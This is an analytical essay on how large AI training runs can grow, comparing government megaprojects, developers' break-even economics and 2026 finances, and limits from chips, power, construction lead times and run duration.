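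The government would spend $732 billion over three years, including about $586 billion on hardware, but the training run would use that hardware for only 100 days. If the chips lose value evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho assume for existing hardware, the run's amortised cost is about $40 billion, or 0.13 per cent of GDP.

This makes Cotra's cap much higher than it first appears. She based her compute prices on chip rental prices, so her 1 per cent covers only the use of hardware during one run. A run with an amortised cost of $305 billion would need more than seven times the hardware in Berg and Ho's plan, or would have to last about two years. Three years of spending at Apollo's peak, even counting all of NASA's spending, would not pay for a run at Cotra's limit.

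### Power, time and the authors' doubts

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They assume that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and they appear to multiply the chips' rated power by the 40 per cent utilisation. But a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. If the chips drew 75 per cent of their rated power, the average that Cottier and colleagues use for GPUs, the cluster would need about 14 gigawatts.

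The higher figure would weaken one of Berg and Ho's main arguments. They reasoned that 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity, due in 2027, could supply the whole cluster, and that building enough generation would cost only about $8 billion. Large power plants have historically taken about five years to build. The government could try to shorten that time with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. The Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating to obtain scarce materials.

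Berg and Ho had other doubts about their estimate. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so much hardware at once would raise its price. Developers also have to do smaller test runs before a very large one, and it is hard to speed up a series of tests by spending more. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

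The schedule also depends on when the spending starts. By the same formula, a project that began buying chips in 2027 could afford about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, unless it took over hardware that companies already owned. Taking over existing hardware could add compute without new money. Berg and Ho calculate that combining the country's computing resources would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 or 5, equivalent to about a year of growth.

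They also found that US companies would spend roughly $244 billion a year on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway if sales kept following their trend. The state would therefore redirect private investment more than add to it. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic is spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Together these come to about 0.3 per cent of GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share. Unlike either company, a government that controlled the chips could devote them all to one model.

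### Whether 1 per cent is a ceiling

The Manhattan Project's cost is what the government spent to build the bomb, and it might well have been willing to spend more. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project ended up costing 15 times as much. According to the histories that Stine cites, congressional leaders had given the project effectively unlimited funding by February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it.

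The government was also spending far more on the rest of the war. If the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of GDP and 1 per cent of federal outlays in the same year, total outlays were about 40 per cent of GDP. A country that believed its survival depended on a training run could therefore spend several per cent of GDP on it for a few years, if there were enough chips to buy.

One per cent of GDP looks high for peacetime. Forecasters chose the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they were exceptional. Stine's third case, federal research on energy technology after the oil crises of the 1970s, peaked at only 0.1 per cent of GDP, even though President Jimmy Carter called the response to the energy shortage the "moral equivalent of war". The same share today would be about $30 billion a year.

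Stine attributes the difference to the purpose of each programme. The Manhattan Project and Apollo responded to a military or political rival, had a single clear goal and produced technology for the government to use. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it could succeed only if private customers bought the results. AI has features of both. China is a rival, but people disagree about what would count as reaching the goal, and most of the customers are private. Private demand makes a large state budget less necessary, since companies will pay for much of the work.

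A group of funders could spend more than one country would. World output is roughly four times US output, so a cap of 1 per cent of world output would be about $1.2 trillion. In Cotra's model, spending would reach this cap about four years later than it would reach 1 per cent of US output. Governments have shared the cost of the LHC and ITER, but they would be less willing to share a technology that they expected to give them a military advantage.

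The argument for a much higher ceiling is that the developer could earn the money back. Cotra suggested estimating how much value a transformative model would create and how much of it the developer could keep, then working out what a rational company would invest. The tournament's threshold for transformative AI was a 15 per cent rise in world output in a single year. If AI raised US output by the same percentage, the gain would be about $4.6 trillion a year. A developer that kept 5 per cent of it would earn around $230 billion a year, enough to recover an investment of 1 per cent of US GDP in 16 months.

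Training costs have risen much faster than 15 per cent a year, so even if the economy grew at that rate, investors would have to commit a growing share of GDP to sustain that trend.

They would do so only if they thought success was likely. An investor certain of the $230 billion a year could reasonably spend more than 1 per cent of GDP to get it. At a probability of 4 per cent, close to the superforecasters' median for transformative AI by 2070, the expected income falls to about $9 billion a year, and recovering the cost of a run of that size would take more than 30 years.

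## What a company can afford to spend on one model

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Andy Jones put the model's compute at $5 million and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital projects, which Jones rounded to $100 billion for all three. A $1 billion training run would have taken 1 per cent of that. For comparison, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

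Jones uses "overhang" to mean a period in which people could build a far more powerful system but have not yet realised that they could. Jones thought that GPT-3 would end this one and that large companies would start projects 100 times its size within months.

### Jones's forecast and what happened

The companies had the money, but they took much longer to spend it. GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, came out almost three years later. Nine months after publishing the essay, Jones called it "shrill" and admitted that convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been harder than expected.

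The essay's next step was a $1 billion model with about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, at an estimated cost of $490 million. Jones had assumed a price of $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day and thought it might fall to $25 at the lowest. Grok 4's cost works out at about $85 per petaFLOPS-day. The estimate of what $1 billion could buy was therefore reasonable, but it took five years for anyone to train such a model.

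According to Jones, further growth, up to $1 trillion, depended on whether such a model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work. Few people would have described Grok 4 that way, but AI companies' budgets kept rising. Customers have paid a great deal for models that do only part of a job. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

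Jones doubted that markets could put $1 trillion into one model, and suggested it might take governments or companies worth $100 trillion. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is less than a tenth of $1 trillion, and Anthropic needs it for much more than one model.

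Jones expected that, without governments or such giant companies, competition between similar models would set the limit on spending by driving profits towards zero. This has not yet happened to the leading developers. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. But rivals are already copying its models. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from companies that broke its terms of use. Most of them were using Claude's answers to improve their own models, according to *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the OnlyCFO newsletter's reading of the prospectus.

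### The break-even condition

Jones asked whether companies could pay for a large training run. Whether they should depends on what the model will earn. A run pays for itself if:

training budget ≤ annual revenue × commercial life × gross margin × share left for the final run

Annual revenue is what customers pay in a year for products based on the model, and commercial life is the number of years before a newer model replaces it. Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving those customers. That remainder must also pay for experiments, salaries, marketing and a return to investors, so only a share of it can go to the final training run. The budget counts only the amortised or rental cost of the chips, because they are still useful when the run ends.

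Suppose a model brings in $70 billion a year for one year, serving customers takes half of the revenue, and the developer can put a fifth of the rest into the final run:

$70 billion × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $7 billion

That is about 14 times the estimated cost of Grok 4. A six-month run at this cost would require nearly $50 billion of new chips, assuming the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use.

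The four terms multiply, so halving any one of them halves the budget. The table changes the example one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Break-even budget |
|---|---|
| None | $7.0 billion |
| The model earns for six months | $3.5 billion |
| Gross margin is 85 per cent | $11.9 billion |
| The final run gets 7 per cent of gross profit | $2.5 billion |
| Prices fall by a fifth and sales volume stays the same | $4.2 billion |
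| Six months, 85 per cent and 7 per cent together | $2.1 billion |

The last row is the closest to Anthropic's position in 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. If final runs took the same share of its research compute as at other developers, they cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion in the first half of the year, or 4 to 9 per cent of its $13.9 billion gross profit in that period. Anthropic could raise that share by cutting experiments, but developers use experiments to find out whether a larger run is worth paying for.

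Models go out of date quickly. OnlyCFO notes that over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from versions released since the start of April. But the commercial life of a final run may be longer than six months, because developers can build several versions on one pretrained base. If a developer released three versions from the same base at six-month intervals, it could spread the base's cost over a year and a half.

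OnlyCFO also argues that a company that must keep replacing its models should count some of its research spending as a cost of current sales. Counting half of Anthropic's research and development this way would lower its gross margin from 85 per cent to about 55 per cent, and counting all of it would lower the margin to about 26 per cent. In the break-even condition, the same expense reduces the share left for the final run.

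The margin is open to dispute. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated it at about 44 per cent in the second quarter, before Anthropic had published its accounts. The 85 per cent figure also excludes the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling its models. After those fees and other marketing costs, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic says customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, and such a shortage temporarily keeps serving costs down. It has warned investors that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

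Price competition reduces the break-even budget by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue, because the cost of serving each request stays the same. In the example, cutting prices by a fifth reduces revenue from $70 billion to $56 billion, while serving customers still costs $35 billion. Gross profit and the break-even budget both fall by 40 per cent, and the developer would have to sell two-thirds more to make up for it. If the original margin had been 85 per cent, the same price cut would have lowered the budget by only 24 per cent.

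A developer can cut prices safely if its models also become cheaper to run. Anthropic says a task costs about 40 per cent less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, because of a lower price and greater efficiency, and that its margins did not fall as a result.

The condition also has to use forecasts, since developers pay for a run before customers pay for the model. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, that would justify a $10.5 billion run, but if revenue stayed at its present pace of about $50 billion a year, it would justify only $5 billion. Developers also risk training a model that nobody wants to pay for. If a third of large runs ended that way, the developer would have to cut the $7 billion budget to about $4.7 billion to break even on average.

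### The developers' finances

Reports of OpenAI's revenue show how uncertain the revenue term can be. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that the company's run rate (current revenue scaled to a full year) was nearing $70 billion. The true figure was about $50 billion. The higher one had apparently included all the revenue that partners earned from selling OpenAI's models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, confirmed the lower figure in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that relays newspaper reports.

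OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its results for the quarter were almost 20 per cent below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that customers had been much less enthusiastic about GPT-6.2 than about GPT-6.

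Anthropic's accounts are public, but most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's accounts comes from leaks. Leaked figures have an asterisk in the table. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion* | $17 billion |
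| Annual pace | about $50 billion, end of November* | about $68 billion, third quarter |
| Cash flow | –$45 billion in 2026 and –$40 billion in 2027, projected* | +$3.4 billion, first half of 2026 |
| Compute commitments | about $750 billion to 2030* | $900.9 billion, including leases |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, private funding round | $1.5 trillion, at the offer price |

CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays OpenAI's projected cash losses from a report in The Information. These losses and the revenue forecast together imply that OpenAI plans to spend about $145 billion in 2027.

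The $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to what it can afford, because $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The loss from running the business was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

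Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger problem than its losses. As of its latest filing, it had promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that was due within a year of the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered all the capacity.

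Not all of this money is firmly committed. Either side can withdraw from Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic can't leave its contracts with Google and Amazon as easily, and owes them at least $224.5 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic has about $237 billion to draw on, before bank fees and any change in its cash since the end of June. It held about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at that time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. It sold $79.4 billion of shares in its public offering (its co-founders sold the rest) and another $26 billion privately to suppliers and partners including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

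### Why capital expenditure is not a training budget

The companies that build most of the data centres spend far more than the developers earn. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The three companies in Jones's calculation account for about $590 billion of this, roughly ten times Jones's figure for their capital expenditure in 2020.

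Most of the hardware bought with these sums is used to serve customers rather than to train models, and much of it has nothing to do with the company's own models. Amazon, for example, rents its chips to Anthropic and to thousands of other businesses. Capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment that will outlast several generations of chips.

By a rough calculation, only a small share of a company's spending on chips may go to one model. Suppose a company spends $200 billion in a year entirely on AI chips. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, the chips lose about $56 billion of their value in the first year. If half of them serve customers and the largest final training run uses a tenth of the rest, that run has an amortised cost of $2.8 billion. The company could instead put every chip into a single six-month run, at an amortised cost of about $30 billion,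 but the chips would earn nothing from customers during that time.

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for this hardware with money from their ordinary business. In the first nine months of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta took in $401.7 billion from operations and spent $257.4 billion on fixed assets. A year later they took in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, and nothing in the same months of 2026.

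Capital expenditure grew by 93 per cent over that year and operating cash flow by 24 per cent. The two amounts are now equal, so the companies as a group can't increase capital expenditure faster than operating cash flow without using savings or outside money. If operating cash flow keeps growing by 24 per cent a year, it will grow far more slowly than training costs have.

Large technology companies have already begun to raise money from investors. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta up to $95 billion. Those three companies and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects $400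 billion of additional debt in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, $163 billion more than the companies' cash income.

SpaceX relies even more heavily on investors. After listing its shares in June, it planned to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. It has also agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

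### Whether spending can keep rising

Revenue growth is the best reason to expect larger budgets. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Its spending on computing rose almost fourfold but fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

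AI companies could also earn far more if their models took over a larger share of human work. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to workers. If AI companies collected 2 per cent of workers' earnings, they would take in $1.2 trillion a year, about ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. Under the assumptions of the $7 billion example, a developer with a quarter of that revenue could break even on a $30 billion run. Jones estimated that even a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 would cost only about $2 a page to run, much less than most people charge for a page of work.

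GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates how much investment in AI would leave people best off over the long run. In the model, more training compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more compute for running AI lets it do more of each task. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Under its standard assumptions, the best level of investment is far higher than what companies were investing in 2025.

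That result assumes that enough compute would eventually automate every task and that the amount needed is attainable, and either assumption may be wrong. The basic version also assumes that investors know their returns in advance. Even if these assumptions hold, the best level of investment for society could be much too high for a company, which pays the whole cost of a run but collects only part of the benefit. GATE is therefore stronger evidence that the potential benefits are large than that any company will spend so much.

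The case against further growth starts with the money companies have already promised to spend. If OpenAI's $750 billion of computing costs fall between 2027 and 2030, they average about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present run rate. If its revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, as it expects, and grows by half each year after that, it would take in about $850 billion over the four years and spend 88 per cent of it on computing. If revenue is only $50 billion in 2027 and grows at the same rate, the total would be about $400 billion, and OpenAI would have to find almost $350 billion elsewhere before paying any salaries.

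Investors have already priced in years of growth. PitchBook calculated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. The low end of that range is five times the third-quarter pace, though a higher margin would justify the same valuation with less revenue. The offering in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

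Long contracts add to the risk because chips lose value quickly. Anthropic has agreed to lease chips through Broadcom for five years. If hardware keeps improving at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, new chips will do the same work for little more than a quarter of the price by the start of the fifth year. A competitor that waited could train an equally large model much more cheaply. Meanwhile, many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can leave at short notice. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

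Investors could lose confidence and stop funding a company before it reached its own spending limit. After the largest data-centre operators published their third-quarter results, they lost almost $900 billion in combined market value. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. Anthropic's shares rose by about a third on their first day of trading, but the Nasdaq index fell by 2.3 per cent the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Investors were willing to fund the most successful developer while losing confidence in AI companies generally.

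Losses could also spread, because these companies invest in, supply and buy from each other. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, they would lose income from its contracts and much of the value of their stakes in it, just when they needed money for their own data centres. OpenAI and other developers would then find it harder to raise funds, even if their own sales were healthy.

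A collapse would probably shrink dollar budgets more than model sizes. The chips would still exist, and if customers needed fewer of them, rental prices would fall. At half the rental price, a surviving developer could do a $7 billion run for $3.5 billion.

### Spending more than a model will earn

The break-even condition does not account for what happens to a developer when a rival trains a better model. Customers can switch quickly. According to a Wall Street Journal chart that Freedom Bunker describes, OpenAI's share of business spending on its own models and a rival's rose from about 20 per cent in January 2026 to nearly 60 per cent after it released GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, so they probably overstate how easily the average business changes supplier.

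Fear of such losses can justify a much larger budget. Take two developers that each earn $70 billion a year on the terms of the earlier example. Each makes a gross profit of $35 billion and spends $28 billion of it on other costs and $7 billion on the final run, so both break even. Suppose the one with the weaker model would lose half its gross profit, or $17.5 billion. Spending an extra $17.5 billion to keep up would then leave it no worse off than falling behind. If both developers do this, each spends $24.5 billion on its final run and loses $17.5 billion, and neither wins any customers from the other.

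Some developers believe more is at stake than a year's sales. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic claimed in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to automate its own research. A company that expects the winner of that race to stay ahead may accept losses on several models in a row.

Compute contracts could also keep the largest training runs growing for a while after revenue disappoints. Once a developer has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, the real cost of a training run is what the chips would otherwise have earned. That cost is high while customers want more than the developer can supply, but if demand falls short and chips sit idle, even a very large run costs almost nothing extra.

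Safety concerns may instead hold spending back. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model in 2026 over security concerns. After the share offering, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise will be harder to keep if competitors do not slow down too, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own.

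How long a company can spend more than its models earn depends on its other sources of money. Alphabet can use profits from advertising, though its shares fell 13 per cent after it reported that its third-quarter spending had exceeded its cash income by $9.1 billion. Anthropic could pay for a $24.5 billion training run from its reserves, but it must also find $70.7 billion for its compute contracts within a year. OpenAI already expects to spend $40 billion more than it takes in during 2027, so it would have to persuade its investors before paying for such a run.

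## Limits that money cannot quickly remove: chips, power, construction and time

A developer with the money for a very large training run still needs chips, electricity and a building to house the chips. Suppliers take months or years to provide more of any of these. Until then, a developer that pays more mostly gets chips that would have gone to another buyer. In 2024, for example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips would grow by only about 35 per cent a year, because TSMC would probably keep raising its prices.

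That estimate was part of a study of whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Such growth would produce a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's. For each possible constraint, Epoch AI estimated the largest run one developer could carry out in 2030 if that were the only constraint.

| Constraint | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
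|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips.

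### Chips

An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. According to Epoch AI, all three have been in tight supply since 2023.

In 2024, packaging limited the supply of AI chips much more than wafers did. The two million H100s that Nvidia might sell that year would take only about 5 per cent of TSMC's wafer capacity for that type of chip. But the four largest designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI.

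TSMC's packaging capacity then rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. Capacity has therefore roughly doubled every year, which is the top of the 30 to 100 per cent range of annual growth that Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed for chip production. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

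The faster expansion has not ended the shortage, because spending on data centres has grown quickly too. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that the gap between packaging supply and demand should narrow from about 20 per cent in early 2026 to about 10 per cent at the end of the year, but that memory is now scarcer than packaging.

A rich buyer could get more chips by outbidding other industries. In 2023, Apple took about 90 per cent of TSMC's most advanced chips, and AI companies could in principle pay more for that capacity. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI until 2030, the largest possible training run would be about ten times as large. But chip packaging and memory production would have to expand to match, which would require new factories.

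The developer can also get only part of the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that the best-supplied company would own about a third of the world's AI computing power and could use 80 per cent of that for one run, or 26 per cent of the total. A third looks too high for a company such as OpenAI. Epoch AI later put OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8 per cent of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold through 2025. With 8 per cent instead of a third, the study's central estimate of the largest run the chips would allow falls from 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹, which leaves no room for training runs to grow faster than the trend.

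### Power

Epoch AI worked out the power for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by starting from Llama 3.1-405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, each of which needs up to 1,700 watts including its share of the servers and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

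power = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The result is sensitive to how fast chips improve. The study assumed that efficiency would rise by 28 per cent a year, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now puts the improvement at roughly 40 per cent. Over six years, the faster rate would reduce the power requirement to about 3 GW.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. A gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that supplying the power, even with carbon capture and fuel included, would add only about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips, or 40 per cent by 2030.

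Delays are a bigger problem. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new plants in the United States have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. A new transmission line takes about ten years, and a large transformer takes up to two. Disputes can delay even an existing supply. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the arrangement would let it avoid paying its share of grid costs, and tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States.

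So far, companies have found power faster than Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 study started from about 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and projected about 30 GW in the United States by 2030. By late November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, already had 15.7 GW, compared with about 9 GW under the study's projection.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects the size of the largest single site by extending the growth rates seen between 2019 and 2025. On those trends, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, use $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power. The building and its equipment would cost about another $90 billion. The table compares these projections with real sites. The entry for Fairwater Wisconsin comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,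 2026* (2026).

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected leader | June 2026 | 0.5 million | 0.6 GW |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.2 GW |
| Projected leader | June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW |
| Meta Hyperion, planned | 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.6 GW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned | 2028 | – | 2.3 GW |
| Projected leader | June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW |

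The figures for real sites cover only computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. Colossus 2 is therefore more than half a year ahead of the projection, which puts the leading site at 1 GW in June 2027. The lead will probably shrink, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

Nobody is known to be building a 9 GW site. Fairwater Wisconsin will need about 2.7 GW, including cooling, so the largest site's power would have to more than triple between 2028 and 2030. That would be slower than recent growth, as the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But few industrial plants use more than about 1 GW, and Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint. OpenAI's Stargate programme has about 7 GW of planned capacity,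 at an estimated investment of more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026), but it is spread over several sites.

Power has probably not limited any single run yet. The largest known run drew a little over 100 megawatts, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*. Colossus 2 has about twelve times as much power. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it could complete a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 20 times the size of Grok 4's. A run of that size was at the low end of the range that Epoch AI projected in 2024 for a single site in 2030.

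### Construction and lead times

In a separate 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait between deciding to buy computing power and using it. The wait is longer for larger purchases, because they depend on things that haven't been built yet.

| Investment in computing power | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
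| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | have a chip factory upgraded | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | have new chip factories built | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because the most important machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. A new factory needs permits and about three years of construction.

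Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait. This slows growth even when investors have plenty of money, because nobody knows how much a much larger model would earn. Investors therefore prefer to fund one tenfold increase at a time and see what customers pay for the results before deciding on the next.

Suppose a company expands its computing power tenfold, sells the resulting models for six months and then orders another tenfold expansion. Its computing power grows 4.6-fold a year if each expansion takes one year to build, but only 1.9-fold a year if each takes three. The company could avoid the slowdown by ordering everything at the start, but it would risk a hundred times as much money on an untested idea. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

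Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion of computing power in mid-2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of computing power in about 2030. Longer lead times would push the date back to about 2035. An extra year for each tenfold increase would by itself delay it by only about two years, so most of the five-year delay comes from Epoch AI's assumption that the waits accumulate as the company grows.

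The size of this effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only four months. Some projects have gone much faster than its table suggests. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, though it counts from when builders clear the land, which leaves out much of the planning. When Epoch AI published the lead-time table, it expected Meta to finish Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects completion in 2028.

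Developers' spending has not slowed yet either. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI expected to slow. This does not refute the argument, because much of the computing power that came into use in 2026 was ordered earlier. The table also covers a company's whole stock of chips, and a developer can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a year or two by giving it a larger share of that stock.

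### How long a run can last

A developer that can't get more chips can train for longer on the ones it has. But a run started today uses today's chips and methods, and a competitor that starts later can use better ones.

Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date and has to choose when to start. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before that date. If chips, methods and budgets together improve the result of a year's training at a continuous rate *r*, then:

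effective compute ∝ *L* × e^(−*rL*)

This is highest when *L* = 1 ÷ *r*. If only the price-performance of chips improved, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, *r* would be 0.32 and the best length would be about three years. The best length would fall to about eight months if better algorithms also tripled efficiency every year, and to about five months if the developer's budget grew 2.4-fold a year as well. The formula assumes that a developer cannot change its chips or methods during a run, and longer runs become more attractive if it can.

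Epoch AI's calculations give similar results. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentions an earlier scenario that capped training runs at six months, but its main forecast uses a limit of one year. If frontier runs keep getting about 1.4 times as long each year, they would reach that limit around March 2029. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval for this date of 2026 to 2036 in one place and February 2028 to November 2030 in another.

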